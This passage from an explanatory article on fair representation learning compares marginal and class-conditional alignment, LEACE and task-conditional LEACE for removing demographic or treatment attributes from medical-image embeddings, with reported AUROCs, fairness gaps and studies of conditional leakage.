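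Its advantage is that it still holds when prevalence changes. If the disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same on a scan, the distribution of Z does not change among sick patients or among healthy ones. Marginal invariance, however, depends on the proportion of sick to healthy patients in each group. Suppose both groups had a prevalence of 20%. The model that looks only for the finding would flag 24% of each. If the prevalence in group 1 then rose to 50%, the model would flag 45% of that group and still 24% of the other, so parity would no longer hold.

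Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal prevalences and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal prevalences. With marginal alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed small (0.05 at first, 0.03 at the end), while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

### How close real methods come to complete removal

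Even after the strongest marginal alignment, probes could still recover sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes the key challenge in the field as the trade-off between keeping task information and removing the attribute.

In a smaller comparison of 51 configurations on edema, Parikh and colleagues found that LEACE left sex recoverable with an AUROC of 0.96, because their probes included nonlinear ones. Obliviator reduced the probes' AUROC to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUROC for edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. A method that released only a disease score instead of all of Z also reduced the probes' AUROC to 0.51, and it kept the AUROC for edema at about 0.83. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

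On the Dutch data too, aligning only the score lowered the AUROC for occupation less than aligning the whole representation did, to 0.81 rather than 0.71. The fairness criteria still conflicted, with a parity gap of 0.01 but an equalized-odds gap of 0.26.

### What the diagnosis already reveals

A hospital that shares embeddings has a different reason to erase the group, which is to keep the recipient from learning it. He et al. separate what the true diagnosis already reveals about the group (the imputation described earlier) from **conditional leakage**, which is what the embedding reveals beyond that.

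With a yes/no label, imputation alone gives an AUROC of at most ½ + ½ × |difference in prevalence|. For the hospital, this limit is 0.65, which the perfect classifier reached earlier. To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues compare only people with the same task label. If Z contains no information about group beyond what the diagnosis provides, the AUROC for predicting group among these people is 0.5.

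LEACE gives both groups the same average Z, and this can create conditional leakage. In the earlier two-entry example, LEACE left one number per patient, the disease entry minus 0.3 times the group entry. Its averages were:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients | 0 | −0.3 |
| Sick patients | 1 | 0.7 |
| All patients | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The groups have the same overall average only because group 1 scores lower within each diagnosis. With the noise in that example, someone who knew the diagnosis could still use this number to tell the groups apart with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.5 using the disease entry alone.

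He and colleagues prove that no linear eraser can avoid this. Suppose healthy patients have the same average in both groups, sick patients do too, and the average for sick patients is d higher than for healthy ones. The overall group averages then differ by 0.3 × d, so they can be equal only if d is zero, in which case no trained linear classifier can detect the disease. This is the linear version of the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

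### Erasing within each diagnosis

Their alternative, **task-conditional LEACE**, drops the requirement that the groups have the same overall average. It calculates the covariance between Z and the attribute separately for sick and healthy patients, then removes both directions with the usual LEACE formula. The hospital needs both labels to fit the eraser but can apply it to new patients without knowing either.

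In the two-entry example, only the group entry covaries with the group within both the sick and the healthy patients. Task-conditional LEACE therefore does not change the disease entry, and the AUROC for disease stays at 0.92 instead of falling to 0.88.

He and colleagues tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The mathematics is the same as for a demographic attribute, and the tube is very strongly associated with the diagnosis. A pneumothorax was present in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone therefore gives an AUROC of 0.886.

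These are the AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, the radiology model described earlier:

| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, given the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the loss that LEACE caused for linear diagnosis, with almost the same conditional leakage. But LEACE would have looked better in a standard audit. After LEACE, the embeddings still add a lot of information about chest tubes within each diagnosis. Results for all patients together hide this, because the embeddings predict chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone gives.

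Most of the accuracy lost with LEACE came from comparisons between patients who had both a pneumothorax and a tube and patients who had neither. LEACE in effect lowered the scores of patients with tubes so that their average matched that of patients without tubes, which made a treated pneumothorax harder to detect than an untreated one. Part of the original accuracy may have come from a shortcut, since a tube is itself a sign of a pneumothorax. But among images without a tube, task-conditional LEACE still did better than LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.808.

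Residualisation, which subtracts each group's average, made conditional leakage worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network could identify who had a tube with an AUROC of 0.944 after residualisation, up from 0.877. The groups' averages differ partly because of the diagnosis, so subtracting them pushes apart patients with and without tubes who have the same diagnosis.

Neither version of LEACE protects much against nonlinear attackers. Task-conditional LEACE also needs enough people in every combination of label and attribute. Few patients had a tube but no pneumothorax, so the fitting data contained only about 100 such images. On new patients, a linear attacker did slightly better after task-conditional LEACE (0.624) than after ordinary LEACE (0.606).

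The results were less impressive on CelebA, where He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. After LEACE, attackers could identify the attribute among people with the same task label about as well as neural networks could among everyone in the earlier test. Task-conditional LEACE lowered the attackers' average AUROC by less than 0.01. It reduced the main part of the accuracy loss by about two thirds for the most strongly associated third of pairs, but made almost no difference for the others. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

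Task-conditional erasure also offers protection only for the task the hospital had in mind. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) tested representations that various methods had made fair while training on one label. Using them to predict a weakly related label from health insurance data could produce a larger parity gap than using untreated data.

### The case for removing some of it

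In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove that marginal removal can't be both effective and harmless when a model will see the same kind of data as in training. Removal is effective if it eliminates information about the attribute that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps predict the label. An ideal model encodes the attribute only if doing so improves its predictions, so removing it must make them worse. The theorem seems to suggest that removal is never worthwhile in this setting.

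The theorem assumes that ordinary training encodes only what the task needs, but real networks encode much more. In Parikh and colleagues' edema data, the prevalence gap between men and women was about 10 points, so predicting sex from the diagnosis alone would give an AUROC of 0.55. Predicting it from the ordinary network's representations gave 0.98. Class-conditional alignment lowered this to 0.60, while the AUROC for edema fell only from 0.839 to 0.834, so most of the encoding of sex was unnecessary for the diagnosis.

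Unnecessary encoding can do harm if the model uses it as a shortcut. Jones and colleagues point out that removal can improve predictions when the attribute and label are associated in the training data but not at the hospital using the model. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that networks with weaker demographic encoding tended to be fairer at other hospitals. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, made race harder to detect and improved fairness. Linear erasure also narrowed some underdiagnosis gaps in the experiment described earlier, although sex and race remained recoverable.

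Parikh and colleagues argue that such benefits probably came from the failure to remove the attribute completely. On this view, a weak penalty on demographic information acts as regularisation, a constraint that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. Their edema results show that a moderate amount of marginal alignment can indeed be better than a lot:

| Strength of marginal alignment | Probe's AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | AUROC for edema |
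|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.839 |
| 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.835 |
| 0.50 | 0.631 | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.835 |
| 0.95 | 0.623 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.830 |

The equalized-odds gap was smallest at a strength of 0.50, and the same was true for cardiomegaly. This can be explained without regularisation. In the hospital example, setting the group weight to zero gave the groups equal error rates. Parity would also require lowering group 1's scores, because more of its members have the finding. As marginal alignment gets stronger, the equalized-odds gap should therefore shrink to zero and then reopen in the other direction.

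The parity gaps fit this account. Class-conditional alignment directly targets equalized odds, and for edema it left a parity gap of 0.054. Marginal alignment would reach the same gap at a strength between 0.50, where its gap was 0.070, and 0.95, where it was 0.009. The amount of encoding left in Z explains the gaps less well, because the probe's AUROC hardly changed between those two strengths.

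Adversarial training gave an even clearer example of fairness improving without removal. Probes could still recover sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, but the equalized-odds gaps were 0.033 for edema and 0.037 for cardiomegaly, compared with 0.10 and 0.09 for the ordinary networks. The two sets of runs may not have used the same mix of patients, however. The adversary may have changed how much the prediction layer used sex while leaving the encoding almost intact.

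Some evidence supports the regularisation account. When Parikh and colleagues compressed the representation without any demographic penalty, the probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.96 to as low as 0.55, while the AUROC for edema stayed at about 0.83. A general constraint can remove much of the encoding, but they do not report whether it also narrowed the fairness gaps. A more direct test would apply the same alignment penalty with randomly shuffled group labels. Regularisation would be the better explanation if the gaps narrowed as much as they did with the real labels, but if only the real labels narrowed them, the benefit would have come from reducing the model's dependence on the group.
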